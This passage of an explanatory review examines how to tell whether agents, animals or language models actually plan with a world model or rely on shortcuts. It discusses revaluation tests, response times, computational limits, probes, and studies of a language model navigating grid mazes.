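Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on it. On a website, for example, logging in may be the crucial step, and an agent can succeed with a poor model of pages it never needs. For a transition with a probability of 70%, a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 100, their method limits the error to about 3 percentage points. But the method requires the true probability as an input, so testers can use it to check an agent's model only where they already know that probability.

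### Containing a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. Block's machine, which looks up its responses in a list, illustrates the difference. If the list held a good response to every goal up to depth n, the theorem would apply, and an experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from the machine's answers even though it does no planning.

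Cifuentes notes that the goals in his proof require very little planning. The agent has to compare the two probabilities to place the right bet, but after that it can move at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually reach every state it needs. Penalizing slow agents would make the choice of route matter, but Cifuentes warns that his result for partly hidden environments might then no longer hold.

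The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanging environment, so it is more relevant to reward revaluation, in which a different destination becomes the best one, than to transition revaluation. An agent could encode an excellent model of a maze and still go the wrong way after two corridors swapped places.

The theorem shows that an agent this competent must have some information about transitions. An ordinary Q-learner trained on one reward could not meet the conditions, because its stored values would stay the same when it received a new goal. But an agent could meet them by planning, by storing a good response to each goal, or by combining the two.

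### Narrowing the candidates

Using several tests can narrow down which algorithms might explain a system's behavior, because algorithms that produce the same behavior on one test often produce different behavior on another. For example, if a system passes both reward and transition revaluation, a fixed successor representation cannot explain its choices. A skeptic can still propose a different shortcut for each test, but this becomes less plausible as the tests become more varied. But the tests can only rule out algorithms that researchers have thought of, and the conclusions depend on the system choosing in much the same way each time.

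Response time alone is weak evidence of whether a person is planning. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* describes the usual view that model-free control is fast and model-based control is slow, but a person who answers quickly may have planned during an earlier rest, and a slow answer may only mean that two stored values are close. Varying the distance to the goal is more informative, because a step-by-step search should take longer when the goal is farther away, while looking up a stored value should not.

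Limits on computation can also provide evidence about mechanism. A language model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive calculations before it begins to answer. If it immediately solves mazes that would need a longer search than this limit allows, it is probably using a shortcut or something it learned earlier. If it succeeds only when it can reason in writing first, it is probably working out part of the solution at the time of choice. This would not prove that it plans, because written reasoning can also help a model recall a rule or read the maze more carefully.

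Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioral tests with internal measurements in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B text maps of entire grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and asked it to move to a goal. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and contained more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model using a rule tied to a particular direction or layout.

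The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went toward the key. We cannot tell from behavior alone whether the model wrongly believed it needed the key, or knew the key was useless and approached it anyway.

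Probes can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a failure to use a correct one. In the navigation task, Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map from the model's activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map and these plans, so some moves that look wrong on the real grid may make sense given the model's inaccurate map. After the model reasoned in writing, its activity held less information about the layout and later moves and more about the next move.

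Luo and colleagues studied the same model and reached a different conclusion. Their probes recovered all 25 squares of the known map in 72% of states, yet the model's move was often worse than the probe's. The two studies are compatible because Luo and colleagues used smaller grids, listed the known squares in the prompt and set the model's reasoning effort to low. The model may fail in one setting because its map is poor and in another because it does not use a good map.

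The probes also differed. Arghal and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to recover the map. These can compute more than a weighted sum, so there is a greater risk that the probe itself computes part of the map. Richens and colleagues argue that a world model found with any trained probe may be in the agent, the probe, or the two combined. Editing the agent's activity and observing its next choice is a better way to find out what information the agent uses, but the edit may also disturb other information.

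### Two uses of "model-based"

Researchers use "model-based" both for the process of planning with a model and for the pattern of choices that planning would produce. They usually define the term by the process but test for the pattern. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum*, for instance, defines the model-based system by its ability to simulate future states, but links the older distinction between goal-driven and habitual behavior to the difference in flexibility.

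"Model-sensitive" could serve as a separate term for choices that respond to a task's structure, without implying that the animal plans. The term appears in the title of *Combined model-free and model-sensitive reinforcement learning in non-human primates* (Miranda, Malalasekera and colleagues, 2020).

"Model-free" can also refer to either a process or a pattern of behavior. Kool and colleagues, for example, define it by the process. A person who does not adjust to a changed transition shows the model-free pattern, but may have a detailed model that is out of date or that they do not use.

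The table shows which meaning various claims require.

| Claim | Meaning required |
|---|---|
| A group of people adjusted to a changed reward | Pattern |
| People with more compulsive symptoms have a lower *w* | Pattern |
| An agent will probably adjust to another change of a kind it has often handled | Pattern, tested on varied examples |
| Stress makes people worse at looking ahead | Process |
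| A brain region or network layer helps carry out planning | Process |
| An agent will adjust to a new kind of change because it plans | Process |

Claims about a behavioral pattern can be useful even if nobody knows what process produces it. A clinic could use a low score on such a test to predict who will have trouble adjusting to new rewards, provided that low scores have predicted this before. But to treat the difficulty, it would help to know whether patients have no model of the task, have the wrong one, or do not use the one they have.

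Knowing which process an agent uses matters most for predicting how it will respond to untested changes. For example, an observer who has only seen an agent adjust to changed rewards cannot tell whether it plans or uses a successor representation, and so cannot predict whether it will find another way when a route closes.
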